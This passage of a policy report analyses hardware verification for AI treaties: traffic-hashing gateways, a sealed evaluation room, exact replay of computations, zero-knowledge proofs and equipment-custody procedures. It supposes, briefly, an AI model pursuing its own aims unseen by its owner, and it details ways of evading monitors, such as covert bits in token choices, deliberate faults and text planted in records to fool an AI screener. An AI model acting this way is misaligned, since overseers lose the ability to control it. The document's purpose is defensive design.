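| 3,200 | Over 99.9% | 96% | 27% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

As with counting chips, a larger cluster wouldn't need more challenges. But even a small percentage of a large cluster's work is a lot. An appendix to the working paper assumes that a cluster of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% would be about 17 million requests a day.

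Suppose the host misreports only 1,000 requests a day, and each record covers one request. With 3,200 challenges a day, the inspectors would have about a 0.02% chance of picking a false record on a given day, and about a 7% chance over a year.

This makes sampling a good check on rules about large amounts of computing. It is much weaker for some of the rules Cankaya hopes to cover, such as bans on using AI for fraud or for help with biological weapons, where a thousand requests could matter a great deal.

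### The Glass Perimeter

The blog post *If you can't trust then verify* (2026) presents a simplified version of the design in Cankaya's working paper. It calls this version the "Glass Perimeter", after the optical fibre between the two sides' machines. Cankaya reviewed a draft of the post, so it isn't independent support for the design.

The main difference from the June gateway paper is the route the hashes take. In the Glass Perimeter, the inspectors' computer signs each hash with a secret key and passes it to the host, which checks it and relays it to the inspectors' headquarters. The host can therefore stop a suspicious message before it leaves the building. The host can't alter a hash without invalidating the signature, and neither side can later deny that the computer produced it. The host could still withhold a hash it found awkward, so the inspectors would need some way to detect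 missing hashes, such as numbering them.

The post also places the audits in a sealed room inside the data centre, whereas the gateway paper suggests a separate facility. The post discusses these audits much more than hidden messages in headers and timing, which take up a large part of the gateway paper.

The post also makes a stronger claim about sampling, that cheating becomes "almost impossible to hide" after ten thousand random checks find nothing wrong. If *n* random checks find nothing wrong, the inspectors can be 95% sure that less than 3/*n* of the traffic is false, which is 0.03% for ten thousand checks. On a cluster that answers 17 billion requests a day, 0.03% is about five million requests a day.

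Both proposals work less well for training than for answering questions. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other, so little passes through a gateway at the edge. Cankaya thinks inspectors would need either a perimeter around the whole training cluster or taps on the much faster network inside it.

The Glass Perimeter post suggests, as speculation, using training methods in which separate groups of chips exchange data only occasionally. Inspectors could then re-run one group's work without taking over the whole data centre. This would work only if re-running the training gave exactly the same result.

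### How much of this exists

The gateway paper contains a design and a software simulation but no hardware test. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. A single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,600 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues wrote the simulation in Python, a slow programming language, so its speed doesn't indicate how fast a real gateway would be.

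Cankaya and colleagues base their case for feasibility on parts that other people have built. Researchers at Rice University turned a programmable network switch into a warden that works on 100-gigabit links. Germany's stock exchange uses 60 specialised devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that twelve circuits on a chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second, more than the 320 they assume for 100,000 AI chips.

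The hashing chip would be an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after it leaves the factory, so a saboteur in the factory would find it hard to know what to alter. But according to Cankaya, nobody had built a warden into an FPGA by June 2026. The stock exchange is also an imperfect precedent, because it faces traders who hide what they are doing, while an AI gateway would have to withstand intelligence services.

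Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, with parts that cost less than the engineers' time. At least one related pilot is under way. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes a system it is building around a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system combines network taps with software that re-runs some of the rack's work to check the results. Amodo is also working on packet hashing and the design of the taps.

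A pilot like this can show that the parts work together, but showing that they are secure requires determined attackers. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one team builds monitoring equipment and another tries to break it. One goal is to detect network traffic above an approved limit. This is simpler than accounting for every packet, so success wouldn't validate the gateway, but the attackers' methods might help test it.

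Several practical questions also remain open. Cankaya asks how to install the taps securely and how to power them, since a power cable could also carry data out. The gateway has to raise an alarm if the two sides' processors disagree, but nobody has settled what kind of alarm channel would withstand a hostile state. A dishonest device could also send about one bit of information with each fault it deliberately causes, so the two sides would need to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

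Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even when the gateway works as designed, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak tens of megabits a second, enough to leak a terabyte in less than three days.

The design also assumes that data has no other way out of the building. A host that could send results out by radio, or have an employee carry them out on a memory card, could bypass the gateway. The host relies on the same assumption, because the splitter shows what the inspectors' processor sends down the fibre but would not detect a hidden transmitter inside the processor. The gateway would therefore need guards and shielding of the kind MIRI has studied, and these would have to protect the host as well as the inspectors.

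### Objections from readers

Cankaya published the working paper, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, partly to attract criticism. One reader commented on the online version that the scheme fails if a government can build data centres that the inspectors don't know about. Cankaya agreed, but left the problem aside as more political than technical. The gateway would make the problem more pressing, because a host that meant to cheat would have good reason to do so at a data centre without one.

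Another reader asked whether the scheme would rule out training a model across several data centres. Cankaya replied that inspectors could sample the links between sites at random, and that future clusters would probably be large enough to make such training unnecessary. Harack, Trager and colleagues assumed instead that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss. If they are right, this gap is more serious than Cankaya suggests.

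A third objection is that random checks deter a government with a lot to lose from getting caught, but might not deter an AI model pursuing its own aims without its owner's knowledge. The model's traffic could also match every hash, because the cluster did produce it.

False alarms may be the hardest problem. Some commenters expected software that looks for forbidden uses to flag many innocent requests, which could hide a host's cheating. Technical faults would similarly hide cheating from the hash checks. With 3,200 challenges a day, a host that misreported 0.1% of its records would produce about three mismatches a day. An honest host would produce just as many if faults spoiled 0.1% of its records.

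The inspectors could still tell the two apart over time if they knew the normal fault rate. In a month, the honest host would have about 96 mismatches and the cheating one about 192, a difference far too large to be chance. Cankaya proposes testing the system before deployment to find out which false alarms are typical. But a host that planned to cheat would have a good reason to cause a few extra faults during those tests, so that its later mismatches would look normal.

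## Running the inspectors' software inside the host's facility

A matching hash shows that the host hasn't changed a record since the data passed through the gateway, but not that the declared model produced the answer or that the agreement allowed the request. To check those two things, a program has to read the record and probably run the model again, so it needs the users' conversations and the model weights.

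Some agreements could be enforced without running the inspectors' software inside the facility. For example, slow cables between chips could enforce a crude limit on the size of training runs. But Cankaya has more demanding rules in mind, under which developers would have to get each model approved before using it, keep its written reasoning readable to humans, and prevent uses such as fraud. Inspectors could learn little about compliance with those rules from the total amount of computing or the share that goes into training.

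### The evaluation room

Cankaya proposes a sealed room on the host's site with at least three small computer clusters. The host trusts one of them, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts the last. The clusters come from different suppliers, run different software and have their own air gaps. Three server racks might be enough for the whole room. A check would go like this:

1. The inspectors choose some of the hashes they have received and send the list into the room over a one-way link.

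2. The host supplies the records behind those hashes, along with the details needed to repeat the computation. Optical splitters give every cluster the same copy.

3. Each cluster recomputes the hashes and reassembles the packets into questions and answers.

4. Each cluster runs the declared model on the same questions and checks that it gets the recorded results.

5. Each cluster runs a screening program, for example to check that the model is on the approved list.

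6. The clusters compare their verdicts. Unless they all agree, nothing leaves the room.

7. The verdict goes out through a device that the host controls, like the one that releases the gateway's hashes, and both sides get a copy. If nothing is wrong, it may contain only the hashes that the inspectors asked about. If something is wrong, it could point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

If a record is missing or doesn't match its hash, the host fails the check. A result that the clusters can't reproduce is more ambiguous, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. Disagreement between the clusters also leads to an investigation, but Cankaya doesn't specify how the two sides would conduct it.

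All the clusters' outputs must match before anything is sent out, so the inspectors' cluster can't send anything out by itself. This rule also lets a guilty host block a damaging verdict by making its own cluster's output differ. The third cluster would help show whose machine was at fault, but rival powers might struggle to find a third party they both consider independent.

Cankaya sets a much stricter limit on leaks for this room than for the host's servers. Even a few bits could matter, because programmable machines under the inspectors' control work directly on the weights. As at the gateway, Cankaya counts a deliberate fault as leaking one bit, but that undercounts the leak if the inspectors can see which check failed. With 10,000 checks a day, choosing which one to spoil conveys log₂(10,000), or about 13 bits, so 20 faults could reveal a 256-bit encryption key. Releasing one verdict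 for each day's checks would limit the leak to about a bit a day, but honest inspectors would learn less about what had gone wrong.

The inspectors must be able to send their list of hashes into the room without any data coming back over the same link. The link would be an optical fibre with a laser at the inspectors' end and only a light sensor at the other, so the equipment in the room would have no way to transmit over it. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, would add a second barrier, and the host could use splitters to check for light travelling backwards. Cankaya hasn't settled which device should feed in the code and instructions.

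### Why the fast computer doesn't know the expected answer

Even the inspectors may not fully trust the cluster they bring. Running a large model takes powerful AI chips, which are too complicated to secure and may come from the host's own country. Cankaya therefore divides each cluster into a small controller and a fast computer, and only the controller has to be trustworthy. The controller checks signatures on programs, manages memory and compares results. These tasks are simple enough that engineers could prove mathematically that its logic is correct. Cankaya cites TrustGuard as a precedent. This research project built a small circuit to check a larger processor's output before releasing it, and the prototype took only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

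The controller gives the fast computer the model and the inputs, but not the host's claimed result. A doctored computer that had the claimed result could return it without doing the calculation. In Cankaya's example, the controller holds back a set of activations, which are intermediate numbers that a model computes while producing an answer.

The host supplies the inputs, so it could hide the false result in them, perhaps in a question invented for the purpose, and a computer doctored to look there could find it. The computer could then pass without computing correctly, which Cankaya concludes is impossible. Using chips from different suppliers in the three clusters would make this harder, since the host would have to doctor all of them.

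### Agreeing on the program

Comparing the clusters doesn't reveal a flaw that they share. Cankaya wants them to have as little code in common as possible, but they still have to apply the same rules and produce identical verdicts. Both sides would therefore want to examine the screening program before it goes anywhere near the secrets. The OPCW's specifications ask for software that officials can compare with a verified original, and software engineers have a good way of doing this:

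1. Each side reviews the source code, which is the program as its programmers wrote it.

2. Each side turns the source code into a runnable program on its own computer. If the build is reproducible, the same source and tools always produce exactly the same file. This takes some care, because ordinary tools may add the date or the name of a folder.

3. The two sides compare hashes of their files. A match shows that both have the program that they reviewed.

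4. Both sides sign the hash, and the controllers in the room refuse to run any program that lacks either signature.

Auditors already do something similar for AI services that use confidential computing to keep users' prompts private. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how they compare the hardware's attestation with published fingerprints of the software built from the source code, while public logs record what ran and when. These checks don't guarantee that a service is safe. After a researcher sent AI providers prompts containing fake secrets and watched for anyone who used them, the marketplace OpenRouter disconnected three providers. One was apparently Phala, which runs only confidential-computing services. This is a small sample, and a leak can also come from a system outside the protected machine.

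A reproducible build also depends on the compiler. If both sides use the same doctored compiler, they will build the same doctored program and their hashes will match. Tolk's advice to buy the compiler anonymously would help here too.

AI offers another way to deal with this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs are about the compiled code, so they apply to the program that runs, whatever the compiler did. They total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), an average of nearly 1.5 million per library. Nobody could read that much, but a computer can check the proofs, so reviewers can concentrate on what the proofs are supposed to establish.

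That is still difficult. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who used a couple of short prompts to get 16 sets of bug fixes for one of the company's programs. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run doesn't show the program is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification. For example, a proof that a screening program never writes outside its allotted memory wouldn't rule out a secret message in the order of its answers.

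Attackers can use the same tools, and Anthropic's researchers write that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in most software. Before signing a program, each government would probably run its best AI models on the source code. The one with the better model might find a flaw the other missed, keep quiet about it, sign the program and exploit the flaw later. The best protection is probably to keep the programs short and allow plenty of time for review.

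But a slow review conflicts with one of the system's main advantages, which is that inspectors could check old records with newer software. Cankaya wants this because a cheating host can't know what future programs will look for. If every new program needs the host's signature, a host with something to hide can refuse to sign. The agreement would have to limit the grounds for refusal and set a deadline for the review.

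The program may be an AI model. Checking a model against an approved list is straightforward, but deciding whether a conversation helped someone commit fraud takes judgement. Cankaya cites a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI model reads private files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error, so each answer reveals at most two bits. The greater danger for the inspectors is that a host could put text in its records to trick the AI into approving them. Cankaya lists protection against this as an open problem.

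### Repeating a computation exactly

The clusters replay a computation to check that the declared model produced the recorded answer. Their result must match exactly, because a cheating host could hide data in any difference the inspectors accepted. Suppose that at one token in a hundred, two continuations are almost equally likely and the inspectors would accept either. The host could send one bit by choosing between them. At the gateway paper's rate of 200 million tokens a second, that is 2 million bits a second, or a terabyte in about 46 days. Slight variations between machines would also cause mismatches between honest clusters in the room.

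Ordinary AI computations often don't repeat exactly, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums among many circuits, and the order of the additions can depend on how many requests they are processing together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference may change which one the model picks, and then the rest of the answer can change.

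Cankaya would have the host record everything that affects the order of calculations: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the host divided the model among its chips, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes during normal operation, so the running log needs only one number for each step. The host would also have to avoid calculations whose order depends on which circuit finishes first.

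With this information, a different kind of computer can imitate the original calculation. Cankaya has done this for Qwen3 4B, a model with four billion weights, using a program that wasn't optimised for speed. A model with a trillion weights, spread over many chips, would be a much harder test. The replay can be fairly slow because it only has to cover a sample, but the slower it is, the smaller the sample.

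### Zero-knowledge proofs instead of a room

As an alternative to the room, Cankaya proposes that the host produce a zero-knowledge proof for each record the inspectors pick. The host first commits to its weights, then proves that the model with those weights produces the recorded answer to the recorded question. The inspectors check the proof on their own computers without seeing the weights, so none of their devices has to handle the host's secrets. However, producing a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer.

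Cankaya bases the estimate of the computing power needed on zkLLM, a system from 2024 that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a computation of 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, one chip could produce about 108 proofs a day, and 100 chips about 11,000. If no proof failed, the inspectors could be 95% sure that less than 0.028% of the day's requests were false. The 100 chips would be only 0.05% of Cankaya's 200,000-chip cluster, but nearly 5 million of the cluster's requests could still be false each day.

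The estimate for larger models is less certain. Cankaya assumes that a model 100 times larger needs only ten times as much work per proof, as zkLLM's results suggest. On that assumption, 1,000 chips would give the same 0.028% limit. If the work grew in proportion to the model, the same limit would require 10,000 chips, or 5% of the cluster.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers proofs of training, gives some independent support for the lower figure. It found that proving time grew only 8.3-fold when the model grew 104-fold. However, its largest model also had 13 billion weights. In models with one to two billion weights, more than half of the proving time went on softmax, a step whose duration depends heavily on the length of the text. That share may well shrink in much larger models, and proving time would then grow more nearly in proportion to the number of weights.

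Newer systems need much less computation to produce proofs. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) took a minute and a half to prove a computation by a model with 32 billion weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles a 400-billion-weight model that uses about 17 billion of its weights for each token.

| System | Weights in the model | Tokens per proof | Time per proof on one chip | Hides the weights? |
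|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 1,024 | About 9 seconds, in batches | Yes |

At FlashProve's speed, one Nvidia H100 could produce about 9,300 proofs a day, nearly as many as Cankaya expected from 100 older chips. With 100 H100s, a day without failures would lower the limit to about 0.0003%, or 55,000 requests. Proving every request would still be infeasible because FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

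That comparison makes FlashProve look better than it is. According to Solberg, whose own system competes with it, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of a reply by default. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard. Sable checks the whole reply, including where it stops, but it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg warns that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, which one chip could produce in three weeks.

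Long requests also take a long time to prove. Sable took 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens, and about half of the work grows with the square of the length. If the work kept growing this way, a request of 131,000 tokens would take around four hours. A host could exploit this by putting forbidden work into very long requests, unless the agreement required the host to prove those too.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help to verify requirements on the pace of AI development. But the proofs have to match what the cluster computes, and these systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. Solberg's whole-number version of one model chose the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. If the differences between tokens were independent, 23% of ten-token answers would be identical. The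 host would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to its users and accept some loss of quality. That loss may be tolerable, since Solberg's versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to avoid this by proving randomly chosen parts of the original computation, with some tolerance for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song designed these settings to catch companies that secretly switch to a cheaper model, a change that affects nearly every step, and they would be far too loose for a treaty. Reducing the tolerated share from half to a tenth would require about 6.6 times as much proving work and still leave ample room for hidden messages.

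*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster check. For a model with 7 billion weights, committing to the computation takes a few milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. But the check discloses some of the model's activations and offers a weaker cryptographic guarantee. It might be more useful inside the evaluation room, where it could speed up the checks without sending the activations to the inspectors.

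The software that produces and checks the proofs also needs review. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports reworking zkLLM's code and finding that a proof still passed after the weights were altered, so the proof couldn't show which model had run. FlashProve's developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, but Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

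Even a perfect proof covers only the request it was generated for. Song points out that it shows the provider holds a valid computation but doesn't identify the chip that ran it. A host could prove every answer it declares while other chips in the same building train a forbidden model, so inspectors would still have to count the chips and monitor the traffic.

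## An equipment procedure for an AI cluster, from approval to departure

No one seems to have published a procedure for bringing inspection equipment into an AI cluster. Cankaya designed the equipment in some detail but left its secure installation and power supply as open questions. Baker and colleagues list ways to vet measuring devices but do not arrange them into a procedure. The CWC has a procedure, but most of the equipment it covers is much simpler.

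In this example, two rival states have agreed to run only approved models, and inspectors must monitor a closed cluster of 20,000 chips. The cluster answers users' questions over five declared links, and each link gets a tap unit like the gateway that fingerprints traffic. Five units run, five are on standby beside them, and ten are kept in a sealed store on site. In the table, "new" marks a change this report adds to fill a gap in the published proposals.

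| Stage | CWC rule | Does it carry over? | Change for the cluster | Origin of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic approval | Members vote on a type and its specification | Yes | Members also approve one open design | Baker and colleagues |
| Notice of the model | Secretariat gives 30 days' notice | Partly | Six months' notice, with hashes of all code | New |
| Familiarisation | Host may examine the item in advance | Yes | Host keeps samples and may destroy them | New |
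| Random selection | None | No rule to carry over | Host picks units to take apart | Baker and colleagues |
| Arrival check | Host checks identity at the point of entry | Mostly | Check moves to the cluster and covers every chip that stores code | New |
| Installation | Host prepares the site and supports the work | Yes | Both sides watch, test and seal | New |
| Operation | Host reports problems, inspectors check at each visit | Yes | Each side's devices also check the other's | Cankaya |
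| Repair | Staff may repair items on site | No | Staff replace a failed unit without opening it | New |
| Removal | Equipment goes home after an identity check | No | Parts that can store data stay until both sides destroy them | New, based on the OPCW's joint-custody rule |

### Before the units travel

Voting on a generic type would work as well for a tap as it does for a spectrometer. Obtaining the tap would be harder, because none is on sale. Under the US government's copy of the treaty, the Secretariat must choose equipment designed for the specific kind of inspection "to the extent possible". The parties to an AI agreement would have to commission the tap. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use a single open-source design that is as simple as possible and that both sides vet and perhaps develop together.

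The specification should separate the rules that protect the host from the technical details that make the unit useful (new). Only a vote could change a rule such as "no radio transmitter", and the certifying body could not interpret it loosely. The certifying body could update a speed or a type of connector by giving notice. The OPCW's list gives both kinds of requirement the same status, which is partly why an AirTag was listed under an entry for receivers that must not transmit.

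A month's notice may be enough for a head torch, but six months would be more realistic for a tap. The notice should include a list of parts with their suppliers, a hash of every program, and the files that configure the FPGA. If any chip came from a new supplier, the unit would count as a new model.

The host would receive samples to keep for familiarisation. A cheating host could also practise attacks on them, and Cankaya warns that attackers can test their methods in secret on replicas. But a host could build its own replica from an open design, so withholding samples would mostly disadvantage honest hosts. The samples should contain no secret keys. Each working unit would create its signing key after installation, and the inspectors would record the matching public key.

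The host would then choose units at random from a large batch and take them apart. Cankaya wants the whole monitoring system to cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Baker and colleagues cite a price of $30,000 for an Nvidia H100, which would put the cluster's chips at $600 million. One percent of that is $6 million, enough for 300 taps if each costs $20,000. The host could take apart 280 and keep 20, and a single doctored unit would have about a 6.7% chance of being among the 20.

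Laboratory time would probably be a tighter limit than money. If one team needs a week to examine a unit fully, 280 units would take that team more than five years. The gateway design allows a quicker search, because the host checks every hash that leaves and so doesn't have to prove that the hash processor's logic is clean. The host mainly has to look for hidden transmitters and extra storage, which are probably easier to find than a few altered transistors.

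### From arrival to the sealed cabinet

The arrival check would be less rushed than under the CWC. Inspectors installing equipment that will stay for months or years don't have to reach the site within 12 hours, so officials could spend days on the check. They could do it at the cluster, as Britain does with sampling equipment. Officials would check the seals that both sides put on the crates after the random selection, compare X-ray images of each unit with images of a sample, and read back the code from every chip that can store code. The CWC's ban on damaging tests would still apply to the units that both sides mean to use. If a unit failed the check, the inspectors could take another from the same batch.

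For equipment that stays on a site, the OPCW text of the treaty requires the host to prepare the place and support the installation. Since inspectors may not operate the plant, the site's technicians would connect the fibres while both sides watched. The inspectors would then send packets with known contents through each unit and check the hashes, and both sides would seal the cabinet. The inspectors should repeat the test later without warning, because a host could behave well only when it knows a test is coming.

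One untested way to keep data from leaving through the power cable (new) is to run each unit from one battery while another charges, with a switch that never connects the unit to the building's supply. A unit that draws 200 watts would use 4.8 kilowatt-hours a day, which a large home storage battery can provide. Someone who measured the charge left in the battery could still learn a little about the unit's activity, perhaps a few bits each time the batteries are switched.

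The air gap also protects the host. Baker and colleagues point out that it stops the inspectors from sending a message to many devices at once, which could help them sabotage a cluster.

### Keeping it running

The CWC's rules for installed equipment suit a tap quite well. The host must immediately report anything that may affect the equipment, and the inspectors check it and its seals at every inspection. If the equipment shows an anomaly, the Secretariat has to find out whether the equipment malfunctioned or something happened at the site. For mismatches between the two sides' devices, Cankaya wants agreed disclosure and investigation steps that reliably establish whether the cause was technical error or malice. The working paper doesn't specify those steps, and they would be hard to negotiate.

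The treaty gives less guidance on whether traffic should continue when a tap stops working. Inspectors must avoid unnecessarily delaying a facility's operation, which suggests letting traffic through. But a 100-gigabit link can carry a terabyte in 80 seconds, so a cheating host could cause a brief fault and send out the result of a hidden training run. Stopping the traffic would prevent this, but it would also let a faulty inspection device shut down a business.

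Stopping the traffic is the safer rule, because a host that deliberately broke both units on a link would only cut off its own cluster. The standby units make the rule tolerable. If each unit is out of service 1% of the time and the faults are independent, both units on a link will be down together for about 53 minutes a year.

The OPCW list provides for some maintenance in the field and requires maintenance kits and critical spare parts at the inspection site. But a technician who opened a tap could alter it, and a tap sent back to the factory would carry any data it had stored out of the building. Staff should therefore replace the whole tap with a spare from the sealed store and lock the failed one away under both sides' seals.

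Ordinary repairs also put the taps at risk. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya and colleagues estimate about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips, which would mean about ten a day in this one. Technicians would come and go often to make repairs, so the taps should have their own locked room.

### Who should supply the unit

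Inspectors would have little reason to believe the hashes from a tap that the host supplied, and the host would have little reason to trust a tap supplied by the inspectors, who bring their own equipment under the CWC. The gateway design avoids this choice by having each side supply the processors it relies on. The design in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* instead sends all traffic through a device on the inspectors' side, though it also aims to ensure that neither side has to trust the other's hardware.

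It seems best for each side to supply its own parts for a network tap, because then neither has to persuade the other that its chips can be trusted. This is harder for a state without a chip industry. Cankaya would treat any processor as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the side relying on it had made and assembled it domestically. Few states could meet that standard, and the others would have to buy a general-purpose chip or borrow one from an ally, which might also want information about the cluster.

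Two sets of parts would be excessive for a simple instrument. One jointly built electricity meter would probably be enough for a whole site.

### Refusing a unit without blocking the inspection

Under the CWC, other members can outvote a state that objects to a type of equipment. In an agreement between two rivals, neither can outvote the other, so if both had to approve every model of equipment, either could block monitoring indefinitely by continuing to find faults.

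The CWC's rules on inspectors are a better guide here than its rules on equipment. A state may reject a proposed inspector within 30 days without giving a reason. It may also object to an inspector later, but that objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the state has notice of an inspection, it can't remove anyone on the team's list. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the Director-General can take the problem to the Executive Council.

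A similar arrangement could work for taps (new). The host could reject an agreed number of individual units without explanation, since others from the batch would replace them. To reject a whole model, the host would have to demonstrate a defect on one of its samples during the six months' notice. After that, it could report a defect but not exclude the model unilaterally. The agreement would always have two approved models from different makers, so that a real defect in one wouldn't end the monitoring.

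Some hosts would be unwilling to demonstrate a defect because an intelligence service might have found it using secret methods. The agreement could allow each side one unexplained rejection of a model every few years, but further refusals would need consequences. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or that an agreement could make the refusal itself a breach of procedure. The second approach is fairer to a host with an honest worry, but the penalty would have to be large enough to deter a dishonest one.

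### Who could certify it

The OPCW's Secretariat certifies its own purchases, but an AI agreement might have no secretariat. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala University, 2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 verification mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. In bilateral treaties, the states inspected each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used an organisation's inspectors about 47% of the time. If the pattern holds, an agreement between only the United States and China would probably rely on each government's own experts.

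A new secretariat would also struggle to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. That comparison probably overstates the problem for certification, which needs specialists in chips and network hardware more than people who train models.

Even skilled certifiers miss flaws. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who in 2020 used a laptop to break an Intel security module that had a high security certification. They found that companies rarely offer more than $100,000 for reports of hardware flaws, even critical ones. A flaw in a treaty's tap would be worth far more to an intelligence service.

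It might be more realistic for one national laboratory on each side to certify the unit separately (new). A small secretariat would look after the samples, run the random draws, and record which code belongs to which model, so it would need careful record-keepers more than chip designers.

If two rival states both approved the equipment, other states could be somewhat reassured, since each rival would want to catch the other cheating. But both rivals' laboratories might find the same flaw and keep it secret, hoping to use it in a third country's cluster.

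### What to do with a unit that has seen secrets

After months in the cluster, a tap has handled a huge number of users' questions and the model's answers, so the host won't want it to leave with the inspectors. The inspectors will want to check it for signs that the host altered it. If the host could destroy the tap as soon as it came out of the cabinet, it could destroy evidence of tampering.

The OPCW's specification for mass spectrometers allows the instrument to leave while its memory stays under joint custody. A similar compromise could work for AI clusters. Cases, fans and glass splitters from the taps could leave after a check. Every part that can store data would stay on the site under both sides' seals until the inspectors could no longer challenge the old records. Until then, the inspectors could examine those parts in a guarded room, with tools that would also have to stay there.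 Both sides would then watch a machine grind up the chips. If they disagreed about a unit, they would keep it until they settled the dispute, as the OPCW procedures require for misused equipment.

Overwriting the memory with random data is not a safe substitute for destroying it. Flash memory has leftover capacity that ordinary wiping may not reach, and Cankaya lists this as an open question.

A tap could also handle less sensitive data in the first place. If the cluster encrypts its internal links, the gateway can hash the encrypted traffic while the host stores the keys for later checks. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* also proposes recording commitments to encrypted traffic. A unit that had handled only encrypted traffic would be much safer to release, as long as nobody later broke the encryption.

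### Replacing a signing method in months

Broken encryption became a more immediate concern on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing them means switching to a different method. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards.

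The two companies are moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. They had planned to do this several years from now, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026). They have given themselves less than seven months, while the OPCW took almost 17 months to approve an uncontroversial temperature logger and 31 months to revise its whole list.

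Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that the CWC's 1997 protocols have largely lasted because chemical weapons haven't fundamentally changed, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. They are probably right about the inspection procedures. The equipment list has become much more outdated; for example, it requires a VGA port. A tap would depend on technology that changes even faster than laptops.

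The joint statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, so the operators of a tap with an older signing method couldn't tell whether that method was safe. A host that relayed the inspectors' hashes could replace them with false ones if it could forge the signatures. A forger could also approve a doctored program for the evaluation room. Hashes that the inspectors had already received and stored would be safer, because forging a signature wouldn't change the stored copies.

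A replaceable signing method conflicts with another aim of the design. Cankaya wants the tap's logic to be non-programmable, since a device that accepts new code can also accept malicious code. There are a few ways to reconcile the two (new):

- Each unit signs with two methods based on different mathematics, and the inspectors accept a record only if both signatures are valid. One signature can cover thousands of hashes, so the second would add little work.
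- Members approve a third method in advance. Five of the ten units in the sealed store use it in place of one of the original two.
- If a method looks weak, either side's laboratory can order a switch by giving a few days' notice, without a vote. Staff then exchange the units as they would for a repair.

The five reserve units would be enough to keep every link running while the factory made more. A government that had secretly broken the third method might raise a false alarm to force everyone to use that method, so the reserve units should also continue to sign with whichever original method still seemed secure.

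### What governments and researchers have proposed

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new inspectorate for AI, with an institutional structure modelled on the OPCW and monitoring modelled on that of the nuclear test-ban organisation. The main layer would be a worldwide network that collects data on power grids, semiconductor exports and the use of cloud services, along with readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit sites after an anomaly or at a state's request, and would visit the most important sites routinely.

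Unusual computing activity could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no state would have to accuse another. This is sensible, given that no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the CWC. It would also make a faulty meter more harmful, since a false reading could send inspectors to an innocent company. The proposal doesn't cover the equipment that inspectors would bring, who would approve it or how a host could check it. This lack of detail isn't surprising, because its three authors developed the proposal from a two-day research event in April 2026.

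Governments have been less specific. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, mentions hardware only in general terms as a way to verify AI activity, alongside human audits and record-keeping software. Britain's proposal, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), starts from the principle that humans must always retain control of AI systems. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), the planned Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Those checks might eventually require instruments inside clusters, but the announced principles contain no equipment rules.

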